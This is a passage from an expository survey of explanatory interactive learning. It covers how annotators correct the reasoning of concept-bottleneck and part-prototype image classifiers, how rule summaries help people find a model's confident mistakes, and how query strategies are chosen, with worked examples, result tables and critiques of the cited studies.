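In their model, a concept module turns the image into a table with one row per object and columns for shape, size, material, colour and position. A reasoning module then predicts the class from the table alone. Researchers call models that combine neural networks and symbols in this way neuro-symbolic. This model resembles a concept bottleneck model, which predicts a list of named concepts and computes the label only from that list.

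The model classifies and explains an image in five steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of features.
2. A component called Slot Attention divides the grid among ten slots. The slots' shares of each cell add up to 1, so they compete for cells, and each slot tends to settle on one object.
3. The module predicts the attributes of the object in each slot. For shape, size and colour it keeps only the most probable value, so "grey" becomes 1 and every other colour 0.
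4. A Set Transformer, a network that ignores the order of the rows, predicts the class.
5. Integrated gradients, computed along a path from an all-zero table to the actual one, give each entry an importance score. The model drops negative scores.

The annotator sees which entries mattered and, from the slots' shares, where those objects are in the image. The prediction can't depend on anything missing from the table. But the importance scores are post hoc, so they could misstate which entries the reasoning module used.

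An annotator who knows the right reasons marks the relevant entries, and training adds this term to the label loss:

λ · (1/N) · Σ_i Σ_d (A_id − e_id)²

Here *A_id* is 1 if entry *d* of image *i* is relevant and 0 if not, *e_id* is the entry's importance score, and *N* is the number of images. The invented scores below are for a large grey cube in a class where size and shape matter but colour does not.

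| Entry | Correct value | Score before correction | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Cube | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Grey | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The squared differences add up to 1.94 before the correction and 0.06 after it.

An annotator who knows only that grey is a bad reason can give the rule "never rely on grey". The learner then applies the right-for-the-right-reasons penalty to the table instead of the pixels, treating the grey column as irrelevant for every object in every image. Giving the same instruction with pixel masks would take thousands of drawings, and none could separate the grey from the cube. An annotator can also limit a rule to one class or one image.

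### CLEVR-Hans

To test the method, Stammer and colleagues built CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The smaller version has three classes, each with 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images.

| Class | True rule | Confounder in training and validation images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey |
| 2 | A small metal cube and a small sphere | The small sphere is always metal |
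| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None |

In the test images the large cube can be any colour and the small sphere can be rubber. The larger version has seven classes, four of them confounded, and some of its rules involve counting objects or comparing their positions.

The pixel-level baseline was a convolutional network. Its corrections were exact outlines of the relevant objects, and training rewarded GradCAM heatmaps that matched them.

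| Model | 3 classes, confounded | 3 classes, unconfounded | 7 classes, confounded | 7 classes, unconfounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.6% | 70.3% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| The same with pixel corrections | 99.7% | 70.8% | 96.1% | 89.3% |
| Neuro-symbolic model | 98.6% | 81.7% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| The same with table corrections | 100.0% | 91.3% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

On the three-class version of CLEVR-Hans, table corrections raised accuracy on unconfounded images by 9.6 points and pixel corrections by only 0.4. After the pixel corrections, the heatmaps covered the right objects, but the network could still be using their colour. On the seven-class version, pixel corrections raised accuracy by 4.8 points and table corrections by 4.0. Stammer and colleagues' conclusion that pixel-level correction fails on CLEVR-Hans therefore fits only the three-class results.

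Even without corrections, the neuro-symbolic model outperformed the convolutional network by 11.4 points with three classes and 6.5 with seven. One likely reason is that the researchers had trained its concept module on similar scenes in which every object's attributes were labelled, while the convolutional network was trained without such labels.

No people took part; a simulated annotator supplied the true class rule for every training image. That is a lot to ask of a person, and anyone who can state the full rule in terms of the table's columns could write it as a short program instead of training a reasoning module.

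Stammer and colleagues separately tested a more realistic correction, "Never rely on grey". Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The classes are the same size, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. The model may have started to put too many images in class 1. Although the correction was true, it made the model worse on the other classes, which an annotator checking only class 1 would have missed.

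### Classifying by resemblance to image parts

Few photograph collections label every attribute of every object. Part-prototype networks, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, need only class labels because they learn their own set of prototypical image parts. A prototype might represent a kind of beak or wing, and the network classifies a bird by how closely parts of the picture resemble each species' prototypes.

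1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of cells, each described by a list of numbers.
2. The network compares every cell with every prototype, which is a list of the same length.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the similarity of the best-matching cell.
4. It multiplies these similarities by weights, adds them up for each class and converts the totals into probabilities.

The similarity between a prototype *p* and a cell *q* is

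act(p, q) = log(d² + 1) − log(d² + ε)

where *d* is the distance between the two lists of numbers and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite when they are identical.

*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2022) uses the crested auklet, a seabird, to show how this can go wrong. Every training picture of the species has a blue square on it, and the network learns the square as a prototype. The table gives invented distances for one such picture.

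| Prototype | Squared distance to best match | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Crest | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Blue square | 0.01 | 4.62 |

If both weights are 1, the auklet's total is 5.31, and 87% of it comes from the square. On a picture without a square, the nearest match for that prototype might be at a squared distance of 4. Its similarity would then be 0.22, and the total would drop to 0.91.

Part-prototype networks are self-explaining, and their explanations are easier to correct in bulk than heatmaps. A prototype of a blue square is a bad reason in every image where it appears, so an annotator can reject it once for all of them, whereas a pixel mask applies to only one image.

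### ProtoPDebug

Bontempelli and colleagues explain why deleting the bad prototype often fails. If training continues, another prototype can learn the same confounder. If the remaining prototypes are frozen and only their weights change, none of them may be useful, because training does little to make a network detect crests when it can get the answer from a blue square. In one of their networks, both prototypes for a species had learned the coloured square. When the researchers forced the two to differ, one still responded to the square and the other to something irrelevant.

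Their method, ProtoPDebug, keeps a record of what the annotator has rejected. It shows the annotator each prototype on the training images, usually five, where that prototype responds most strongly. The annotator clicks to mark the highlighted part as a confounder or, optionally, as a good part to keep. ProtoPDebug cuts out the box containing 95% of the response and stores it as forbidden or valid, either for one class or for all of them. It then retrains the network and shows the new prototypes, repeating the process until the annotator finds no more confounders.

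Two added losses use the stored cut-outs. The forgetting loss is

ℓ_for = (1/v) · Σ_y max act(p, f)

where *v* is the number of classes and the maximum is over all prototypes *p* of class *y* and all cut-outs *f* forbidden for that class. In the auklet example, if the picture's square is the forbidden cut-out, the square prototype contributes 4.62. Moving it to a squared distance of 4 would reduce that to 0.22. Since the cut-out stays in the forbidden set, any other prototype that drifts towards the square incurs the same penalty.

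The remembering loss does the reverse for valid cut-outs *g*:

ℓ_rem = −(1/v) · Σ_y min act(p, g)

It raises the similarity of the worst-matching pair in each class, which stops the network from losing good parts. But it could also pull a prototype of a head towards a valid cut-out of a wing and make the two less distinct.

Bontempelli and colleagues first tested the method on five bird species, three of them marked with coloured squares in training. With three forbidden cut-outs, one per square, the network performed as well as one trained without squares. An earlier method, IAIA-BL, penalises prototypes that respond to pixels an annotator has marked as irrelevant. Three masks did not improve its performance, and it still fell short with a mask for every training image. However, a fixed coloured square is easy to forbid because one cut-out represents all its appearances almost perfectly.

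### Ten strangers and a set of bird photographs

The next experiment used real annotators and naturally occurring confounders. Bontempelli and colleagues trained a network on 20 bird species whose recognition depended heavily on the background, then corrected it for the five worst affected. In each round, ten laypeople recruited online judged whether each highlighted patch covered part of the bird or only background. ProtoPDebug treated a patch as a confounder if at least eight of them chose background.

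The annotators took an average of six seconds per image and agreed 96% of the time. They identified 19 of 97 patches as background in the first round, 6 of 74 in the second and 3 of 78 in the third, when the procedure accepted every prototype. One person could have judged all 249 patches in about 25 minutes.

| Species | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.54 |
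| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The share of the prototypes' response that fell on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.90. Scores for individual species are rough, since the test set has only about 28 pictures per species. After one round of corrections, the network stopped using branches and sky but began to use the sea for another species, so a single round would not have been enough.

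This is one of the few cases where people's own corrections improved a network, and the cost was low. But the annotators answered an easier question than they usually would in explanatory active learning. They only had to recognise a bird, without knowing which features distinguish a flycatcher. A program with outlines of the birds could have given the same answers.

For the harder task of detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, the researchers gave the feedback themselves and rejected only obvious confounders, such as areas outside the body. On X-rays from collections not used in training, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54, which is still far too low for medical use. Without the remembering loss, the final F1 was only 0.40.

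### Later tests of removing concepts

ProtoPDebug retrains the network after every round, and on a large network the annotator may have to wait a long time. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid retraining by preparing many good models in advance. Their system, Proto-RSet, keeps the prototypes fixed and looks for every set of weights *w* whose training loss stays below a chosen limit θ. Near the best weights *w\**, these sets fill an ellipsoid:

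½ (w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*) ≤ θ − ℓ(w\*)

Here *ℓ* is the training loss, and the matrix *H* describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction. Removing a prototype means looking for a point in the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero.

For example, suppose two overlapping prototypes both have a weight of 1, and *H* has 2 on the diagonal and 1.6 off it. Setting the first weight to zero without changing the second raises the loss by 1. Also raising the second weight to 1.8 limits the increase to 0.36. If the loss can rise by at most 0.5, only the second option is acceptable, and Proto-RSet can find it in seconds. If no point in the ellipsoid has a zero weight for the first prototype, the system tells the user that it can't remove that prototype.

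Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training pictures of 100 of 200 bird species and asked 31 people recruited online to remove every prototype that focused on a square. Each person removed an average of 81 prototypes in 34 minutes. Proto-RSet needed 2.1 minutes of computation for this, and ProtoPDebug needed 93.7 minutes. Average accuracy barely changed with either method, but accuracy varied much more between users with ProtoPDebug.

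Proto-RSet can fail to remove a confounder because it accepts a change only if the loss on the training data stays low, and the training data contain the confounder. In a test on skin lesions, Donnelly and colleagues selected ten of 21 prototypes that looked redundant or didn't focus on the lesion. The system removed nine, and accuracy went from 70.4% to 71.0%, but it rejected the tenth removal. When the researchers forced that removal, accuracy fell to 57.9%. They take this as proof that the rejection was sensible, but it could equally mean that the network depended on a confounder that was also present in the test images.

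In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) had six people look through each model's concepts and strike out those that seemed spurious. Their main dataset, Waterbirds, mostly shows waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. They report accuracy on the group the model classifies least accurately, such as waterbirds on land, where relying on the background leads to errors.

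The researchers' method, CBDebug, uses these choices to reweight the training images. It records how strongly the rejected concepts respond to each image, then trains a second model to distinguish the real pairs of responses and labels from pairs with shuffled labels. If this model gives an image's real pair a probability η of being shuffled, the image gets a weight of η/(1 − η). For example, if 1,000 training images were split evenly between two kinds of bird, with 475 waterbirds on water and 25 on land, shuffling the labels would put about 250 images in each group. A waterbird on water would then get a weight of 0.53, and a waterbird on land a weight of 10. CBDebug also blends rejected concepts into images with low weights, without changing their labels, much as CAIPI makes counterexamples.

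Enouen and Galhotra tried this on PIP-Net, a part-prototype network, and on a concept bottleneck model that scores images against written concepts such as "beach". The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and a second dataset, MetaShift.

| Correction | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Bottleneck, Waterbirds | Bottleneck, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
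| Remove concepts | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Remove, then retrain | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | 52.4% | not tested | not tested |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

ProtoPDebug made no difference on either dataset. Perhaps a few cut-outs can't represent backgrounds as varied as forests, lakes and beaches. Removal alone seriously harmed the bottleneck model, which started with only 10 to 30 concepts. After ordinary retraining, the model replaced "beach" and "forest" with "water" and "bamboo", the relapse Bontempelli and colleagues had predicted. CBDebug did best throughout, though its results for the bottleneck model on Waterbirds varied widely between sessions.

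On Waterbirds and MetaShift, a language model could also judge which written concepts to remove about as well as people could. When a language model replaced the six people, CBDebug's worst-group accuracy for the bottleneck model was 58.3% on Waterbirds and 87.5% on MetaShift, about as good as with human feedback.

### Prototype networks and uncertainty queries

In all these studies the annotator reviews the model's concepts, and the model never selects unlabelled images for labelling. *ProtoAL* (Santos and de Carvalho, 2024) put a part-prototype network into an active learning loop to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The network had six prototypes for healthy eyes and six for diseased ones. It started with 100 labelled images and queried 30 more each round. To estimate uncertainty, the researchers ran the network ten times on each unlabelled image, with a random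 set of its units switched off each time, and averaged the results.

| Model | Area under precision-recall curve | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, all labels | 0.846 | 86.6% |
| Prototype network, all labels | 0.790 | 81.9% |
| Prototype network, random queries | 0.777 | 79.8% |
| Prototype network, uncertainty queries | 0.794 | 81.5% |

With uncertainty queries, the prototype network needed 581 labels, or 77% of the full 759, to match the one trained on all of them. This saving is modest, and the evidence that it came from the choice of queries is weak, because the difference in accuracy between uncertainty and random queries amounts to four of the 238 test images. The prototype network was also about five percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network.

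In ProtoAL, annotators only supply labels and don't accept or reject prototypes. The study is therefore an example of active learning with an interpretable network, but not of explanatory active learning.

*Explainable Interactive Machine Learning* (Parise and Mac Namee, 2024) proposes having a doctor accept or reject prototypes and edit rules built from them, such as "if prototype A and prototype B are present and prototype C is not, predict class B". The experiments so far only compare query strategies on medical images, using stored labels and no prototypes. Uncertainty-based queries usually beat random ones when the model was a large network.

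### When the concept itself is wrong

A concept-based model can go wrong by giving weight to a concept that is a bad reason, as when it uses grey to recognise class 1, or by detecting a concept that isn't there. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives an example of the second fault, in which a model predicted "barbershop" because it strongly detected "a sign that says barbershop" in a picture with no such sign. Deleting the concept for that picture corrected the prediction. But an annotator who told the model never to rely on the concept would make the model worse, because such a sign is an excellent reason to predict a barbershop.

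Corrections to weights can't repair faulty detection. When Stammer and colleagues gave their reasoning module the true tables instead of the predicted ones, the corrected model was nearly perfect on the unconfounded images, so most of its remaining errors with three classes, about 9%, must have come from the concept module. Retraining that module takes concept labels, which come automatically with computer-generated scenes but require someone to check every attribute in real photographs.

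Enouen and Galhotra warn of concept leakage, in which the values of even an accurate concept convey extra information about the image. For instance, a network might always detect a wolf's face correctly but output 0.97 when there is snow and 0.93 when there isn't. The next layer could then use this information about the snow, while the explanation would show only the face. Stammer and colleagues' model rounds shape, size and colour values to 0 or 1, which removes such small differences for those attributes.

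Learned parts have no names, and one prototype may respond to two unrelated things. An annotator must then either reject the good part with the bad or keep both. In a user study for *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), people could flag such a prototype and sort its patches into two groups, from which the system made two new prototypes. They then judged whether each new prototype was more consistent than the original. Consistency also varies between methods. For *DisParQ* (2026), 120 people rated how consistently learned parts showed a single concept, and the study's own method scored significantly higher than PIP-Net.

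Correcting a detected concept usually fixes only that concept in that image. If an annotator tells an ordinary concept bottleneck model that a bird has webbed feet, the model's estimate of whether the bird has a duck-like body stays the same. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) lets a correction also update the estimates of other concepts by assuming that each image belongs to one of several hidden types, each with its own probability for every concept.

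Suppose an image is equally likely to be either of two types. Webbed feet have a probability of 0.9 in the first type and 0.1 in the second, and a duck-like body has a probability of 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second. Before the correction, the probability of a duck-like body is 0.5. Once the annotator confirms webbed feet, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first type to 0.9, and the probability of a duck-like body rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Park found that corrections improved predictions more with this model than with earlier ones on all four datasets.

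With dozens of concepts per image, annotators can't check them all. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) notes that the value of a correction depends on which concepts and images people look at, and in its tests people first check the concepts most likely to change the prediction. This is sensible for fixing wrong answers, but it could miss a model that is right for the wrong reasons, because its answer on that image needs no change.

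## Rules that help a person find the model's mistakes

In explanatory active learning, the annotator sees explanations only for the examples that the model picks. Uncertainty sampling rarely picks confident mistakes such as the husky in deep snow, so the annotator could approve a hundred sensible explanations without discovering that the model relies on snow. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) argue in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* that this can lead people to overrate the model. They propose summarising the whole model as a short list of rules and letting a person look for examples that the rules get wrong.

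### Unknown unknowns

Researchers call an example a known unknown if the model is uncertain about it, and an unknown unknown if the model is confident but wrong. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) pointed out in *Beat the Machine* that uncertainty sampling selects known unknowns and avoids unknown unknowns. Popordanoska and colleagues add that unknown unknowns are common when one class is rare or when the data change over time.

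Attenberg and colleagues worked with a classifier meant to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech, which are fewer than one in a thousand. If such a classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, it misses one hateful page in twenty. Someone checking random pages would have to read about 20,000 to find one miss, and would also find about 1,000 harmless pages flagged by mistake.

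The researchers therefore paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to find pages that the classifier got wrong. The reward rose with the classifier's confidence, up to 50 cents a page. Of the pages people submitted, 27% were errors, compared with 9% in a random sample spread evenly over the classifier's confidence scores. For a second classifier, which detected adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. The classifier had been completely confident in a quarter of the errors people found. The comparison favours the searchers somewhat, because they could see the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page. But they saw no explanations, so they had to guess where the classifier was weak.

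### Narrative bias

Over a session, the predictions and explanations for the queries form what Popordanoska and colleagues call a narrative, from which the annotator judges the model. Narrative bias is the gap between the model's performance on the queries and its performance in general. They define it with losses:

(1/T) · Σ L_t(x_t) − R_T

Here *x_t* is the query in round *t*, *L_t(x_t)* is the loss of that round's model on it, *T* is the number of rounds, and *R_T* is the final model's expected loss over all the data. Their experiments use a different measure:

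narrative bias = F1 on the queries − F1 on the test set

The first version of the score, which uses losses, has the opposite sign to the second, which uses F1 scores. For example, losses of 0.1 on the queries and 0.5 in general give −0.4, while F1 scores of 0.9 and 0.5 give +0.4. All the published scores use the second version, so a positive score means that the queries make the model look better than it is.

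To produce the problem on purpose, the researchers placed 100 red points in 25 tight clusters on a five-by-five grid and filled the space between them with 941 blue points. The classifier starts with five labelled points, which cover very few of the clusters, and it confidently labels the others blue. Uncertainty sampling then queries points around the edges of the clusters already found, and after 140 queries it had still found only a few. Averaged over runs of 100 queries, the classifier's F1 was about 0.86 on the queries but only 0.52 on the test set, a narrative bias of 0.34. A query rule that also favoured representative points did little better, with a bias of 0.30.

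The researchers also used 15 ordinary public datasets from the UCI repository, a standard collection, and there the bias usually went the other way. Uncertainty sampling had a negative bias on 12 of them and a bias of at most 0.08 on the other three. A negative bias is expected because uncertainty sampling picks hard examples, which make a model look worse than it is. The objection therefore applies to data with whole regions of confident mistakes, and much less to explanatory active learning in general.

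These scores measure only predictions. Explanations could be biased in the same way, which would matter more for a model that is right for the wrong reasons. Few datasets include correct explanations for comparison, so this is hard to check.

A developer could avoid being misled by labelling a separate random sample. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, an earlier 2020 paper by Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, argues that a validation set does not give the same information as a global explanation. That seems right, since a score shows how often the model is wrong but not where. The sample also uses up labels. In simulations of people labelling texts, *Tradeoffs in Sampling and Search for Early Stage Interactive Text Classification* found a trade-off between improving a classifier and getting an unbiased estimate of its performance.

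### Explanatory guided learning

In guided learning, an older method, a person searches for examples of a rare class without seeing what the model predicts. Explanatory guided learning adds a global explanation to help with the search:

1. Fit a classifier *h* to the labelled examples.
2. Build a simpler model *g* that imitates *h* and consists of readable rules.
3. Show the person the rules, along with the examples that each one covers.
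4. The person supplies one or more examples that the rules get wrong, with the correct labels.
5. Add these to the training set and repeat.

Step 2 is called distillation. It looks for the rules that minimise

M(h, g) + λ · Ω(g)

where *M* measures how much the rules disagree with the classifier, *Ω* measures how complicated they are, and a larger λ gives simpler but less faithful rules. HINTER (Human-INiTiated Explanatory leaRning), the version that Popordanoska and colleagues tested, gets its rules from a decision tree. One rule, from data on hepatitis patients, predicts death if the patient is between 38.5 and 48.5 years old and a blood value called "alk phosphate" is above 73. A doctor could quickly judge whether that makes sense and, if not, point to a patient who survived. HINTER usually produces between 5 and 30 rules, while the datasets contain hundreds or thousands of examples.

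For the husky classifier, a rule might be "if there is snow, predict wolf". The annotator could respond with a photograph of a husky in snow. This requires rules about features such as snow. But as Teso and colleagues note, most rule-based methods use only the original features of the data, which in a photograph are pixels.

Explanatory guided learning is a form of explanatory interactive learning but not of active learning, because the person picks the examples. Popordanoska and colleagues stress that showing rules during active learning would not have the same effect, because the model would still pick the queries. This is true of what the model learns, but the rules might still give the annotator a more accurate impression of the model.

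Other methods let people edit the rules directly. Teso and colleagues describe a system for loan decisions in which a user can change an age limit or delete a condition such as "gender = male". One edit affects every application the rule covers, so its effects are easier to predict than those of changing a feature's weight. The system stores the edits as a layer on top of the model, so the model needs no retraining. However, results get worse once the edits differ too much from what the model does. Another method, FROTE, generates training examples that follow the edited rules, and it can handle larger changes. With either method, experts may write conflicting rules, and someone has to choose between them.

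### A guarantee from the theory of teaching

Popordanoska and colleagues support their approach with a theorem about teaching sets. A teaching set is a set of labelled examples that rules out every classifier except the right one. If the classifier is a cut-off on a line, the two points closest to it, one on each side, are enough, however many points there are.

*Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) studies a teacher who does not know which classifiers the learner can represent. If the teacher also cannot see the learner's predictions, it may have to label every example. A teacher who can check the predictions needs far fewer labels when there are many examples. In the proof, each example starts with a small weight. The teacher repeatedly doubles the weights of the examples the learner gets wrong until those weights add up to at least 1, and gives the learner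 any example whose weight passes a random threshold. The teacher is therefore most likely to teach the examples that the learner keeps getting wrong.

Popordanoska and colleagues apply the same proof to rules. With probability at least 1 − δ, teaching ends within t · log₂(2n) rounds, and the expected number of examples is at most

(1 + t · log₂(2n)) · (ln G + ln(1/δ))

Here *n* is the number of possible examples, *G* is the number of possible sets of rules, and *t* is the size of the smallest teaching set for the right rules. If *t* is 10, *G* is a million and δ is 0.05, the limit is about 3,500 for a million examples. For a thousand examples, it is about 1,860, which is more than the total number of examples, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at that size.

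The resulting classifier can still be wrong on a share 2ρ of the examples, because rules only approximate a classifier. Here ρ is the largest share of examples on which any classifier disagrees with its own rules. Let *h\** be the right classifier and *g\** its rules. When teaching ends, the learner's rules *g* agree with *g\** everywhere, so

L(h, h\*) ≤ L(h, g) + L(g, g\*) + L(g\*, h\*) ≤ ρ + 0 + ρ

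where *L* is the share of examples on which two classifiers disagree. The learner may differ from its rules on a share ρ of the examples, and the right classifier may differ from its own rules on another ρ. If ρ is 10%, the learner could be wrong on 20% of examples although every rule is as it should be. HINTER's rules usually matched the classifier's predictions with an F1 above 0.80. That is not an error rate, but it suggests that ρ could be large enough to matter. More detailed rules would reduce ρ and take longer to read.

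The teacher in the proof checks every example in every round against the rules of the right classifier, which no person could do. Dasgupta and colleagues considered their algorithm better for teaching machines than for teaching people because it checks so many predictions, and a human teacher would have to make the same checks.

### Results with a simulated annotator

Popordanoska and colleagues compared HINTER with guided learning and two kinds of active learning. Each run began with five labelled examples and added 100 more, one at a time. HINTER's simulated annotator knew every correct label. It usually picked the rule with the lowest F1 and returned a random mistake from the examples that rule covered. For guided learning, a program drew examples from the two classes equally.

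The researchers also made a version of each UCI dataset with planted unknown unknowns. They divided the data into 100 clusters, reversed the labels in ten of them, and gave the reversed examples 25 times the normal weight. The table shows average F1 over the whole run for some of the datasets.

| Dataset | Uncertainty sampling | Uncertain and representative | Guided learning | HINTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
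| Red and blue points | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Wine | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Phoneme | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Credit, planted errors | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Banknote, planted errors | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

HINTER did much better on the red and blue points because its annotator kept supplying red points from clusters that the classifier had missed. Guided learning also supplied plenty of red points, but many came from clusters the classifier had already found, and there were too few blue points to mark where the clusters ended.

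The results on the UCI datasets are mixed. HINTER beat all three competitors on 5 of the 15 original datasets, tied with the best on 3 and fell behind on 7. With planted errors, it won on 5, tied on 2 and fell behind on 8. Most of the gaps are only a few hundredths, and beating the best of three competitors is a demanding standard. Still, HINTER scored 0.77 on the planted version of banknote against a competitor's 0.85, so the claim that it performs similarly to or better than every competitor on all the planted versions can't be right. In an appendix, Popordanoska and colleagues list three datasets as exceptions, but banknote is not one of them.

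HINTER also had the lowest narrative bias on every dataset, but this is largely a result of how the experiment was designed. On seven of the original UCI datasets, its bias is exactly the negative of its test F1. On census data about adults, for example, the bias is −0.64 and the test F1 is 0.64. Its F1 on the queries must therefore have been zero, as it would be for any method whose annotator returns only mistakes. Someone who judged the classifier by these examples alone would think it was always wrong. Popordanoska and colleagues acknowledge that a low bias has a different meaning for HINTER, and take it to show that the rules are useful for finding mistakes. But the simulated annotator found the mistakes by looking up the correct labels. It would be more informative to show people the rules, ask them how accurate they think the model is, and compare their estimates with its actual accuracy.

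The bias scores for the planted versions are hard to interpret. The score is a difference between two F1 scores, so it can't exceed 1, but guided learning scored 17.89 on one version. The extra weight on the reversed examples may have entered the calculation.

Another problem is that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. HINTER's annotator knew which examples the classifier got wrong, and none of the competitors used that information. An annotator who returned random mistakes without any rules would have been a fairer comparison. One of the experiments comes close to this. To simulate less attentive people, the researchers made the annotator pick rule *i* with a probability proportional to

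exp(θ · m_i)

where *m_i* is 1 minus the rule's F1. For three rules with F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the annotator almost always picks the worst at θ = 100, the setting for the main results, but picks it only 37% of the time at θ = 1. Lowering θ to 1 made little difference on the red and blue points or the banknotes, and it improved the results on German credit data. Popordanoska and colleagues conclude that the method works even with inattentive people. However, the inattentive annotator still returned a genuine mistake whenever there was one to find. If picking rules almost at random works about as well, most of the benefit may come from being given mistakes and little from the rules.

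### Rules in front of real people

No people took part in the HINTER experiments. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) had already shown rules to workers on Mechanical Turk, though to find the model's mistakes and not to retrain it. One example rule predicts that a film review is positive if it contains "best" but not "bad". The worker sees a review that matches the rule and reports it if it is negative. Otherwise, the worker tries to rewrite it so that it becomes negative but still matches the rule, perhaps as "The best part was the closing credits."

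The researchers gave one point for every unknown unknown found and subtracted a penalty for each action a worker took. Their method scored 32% to 69% higher than an algorithm that picks confident examples by itself. Without the rules, workers did much worse on food reviews and text messages, but not on film reviews. Vandenhof and Law attribute the exception to the film rules' low precision of 60.7%, which means that many reviews that matched a rule did not get the confident prediction it described. Rules can therefore help real people find a model's confident mistakes, but probably only if the rules describe the model's predictions accurately.

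### The cost of reading rules

Popordanoska and colleagues accept that a set of rules takes more effort to read than an explanation of one prediction, but they argue that the effort is justified when overestimating a bad model would have serious consequences. Their comparison counts only labels, but a person in HINTER's place would have to look through 5 to 30 rules before each of the 100 examples, or up to 3,000 in all. Supplying several examples per round would reduce the reading, as would showing only the rules for regions where mistakes are serious.

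Popordanoska and colleagues also suggest alternating between the two methods. The model would normally pick the queries, and the system would show the rules at regular intervals, when the person asks for them, or when new labels no longer change the model much. Labels would have little effect when uncertainty sampling is stuck around a few known clusters, but also when the model has learned all it can. They left the combination to future research, but it has some theoretical support. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) showed that letting people search for counterexamples as well as label the model's queries can bring exponentially large improvements on some problems.

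### Reading explanations as a query strategy

Nguyen and Ghose (2023), in *Are Good Explainers Secretly Human-in-the-Loop Active Learners?*, argue that using explanations to gather data is itself a form of active learning. They consider a developer who reads explanations for a random sample of predictions, notices something odd, and collects similar examples for labelling. The explanations and the developer's judgement together determine which examples get labelled, so they form a query strategy, partly carried out by a person. If so, the practice should be compared with automatic strategies on the accuracy each achieves for a given number of labels. The same reasoning applies to explanatory guided learning.

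Testing this with people is expensive, so Nguyen and Ghose replace the developer with a formula. It assumes that the developer is looking for pairs of examples with similar explanations but different predictions. The priority of example *i* in the sample is

C_i = Σ_j A_ij · B_ij

where *A_ij* measures how similar the explanations of examples *i* and *j* are, and *B_ij* is 1 if their predicted labels differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose that one review has explanation similarities of 0.7 and 0.8 to two others, and the classifier gives both of those the opposite label. Its priority is 1.5, while theirs are 0.7 and 0.8. The program then sends for labelling the unlabelled examples that most resemble the high-priority ones.

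The formula was tested on SST-5, a collection of sentences labelled by sentiment, starting with 100 labels and adding 200 per round. It scored higher than uncertainty-based strategies in the first few rounds and then levelled off, while those strategies were not significantly better than random selection. The evidence is limited because it comes from four runs with one dataset and one type of model, and nobody has checked whether real developers choose examples as the formula does.

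These rules may not help a person find the model's mistakes. Nguyen and Ghose open with two restaurant reviews that a classifier labels positive. One is sincere, and the other sarcastically praises the food next to a one-star rating. A developer who saw that the classifier had relied on similar words in both would notice the mistake. But because both predictions are "positive", *B* is zero for this pair and the formula ignores it. The sarcastic review can get a high priority only if its explanation also resembles that of a review with a different predicted label. The formula would likewise ignore a pair of photos, one of a husky and one of a wolf, if the classifier labeled both "wolf" because of the snow.

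## How the machine chooses which examples to query

When the model picks the examples in explanatory active learning, it nearly always uses uncertainty sampling, which selects the examples it is least sure about because their labels should help most. Correcting the model's explanations may be more useful on other examples, such as a photo of a wolf in deep snow that a wolf-versus-husky classifier confidently gets right because of the snow.

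In 2022, Teso and colleagues wrote that a system should request corrections such as pixel masks only when a label is not enough, because corrections take more effort than labels. They added that it should find the examples where a correction would help most, and they called the area "completely unexplored". Several groups have since proposed query rules, some based on the model's confidence and others on the explanation itself.

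### Uncertain and confident queries

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* compares querying examples the model is uncertain about with querying examples it is confident about. The first author picked 1,830 photographs that each show one person from MS COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and labelled half male and half female. Classifiers trained on such photographs often rely on clothing, objects or surroundings that are associated with one sex in the training data. MS COCO includes an exact outline of each person, and the researchers treated everything outside it as irrelevant.

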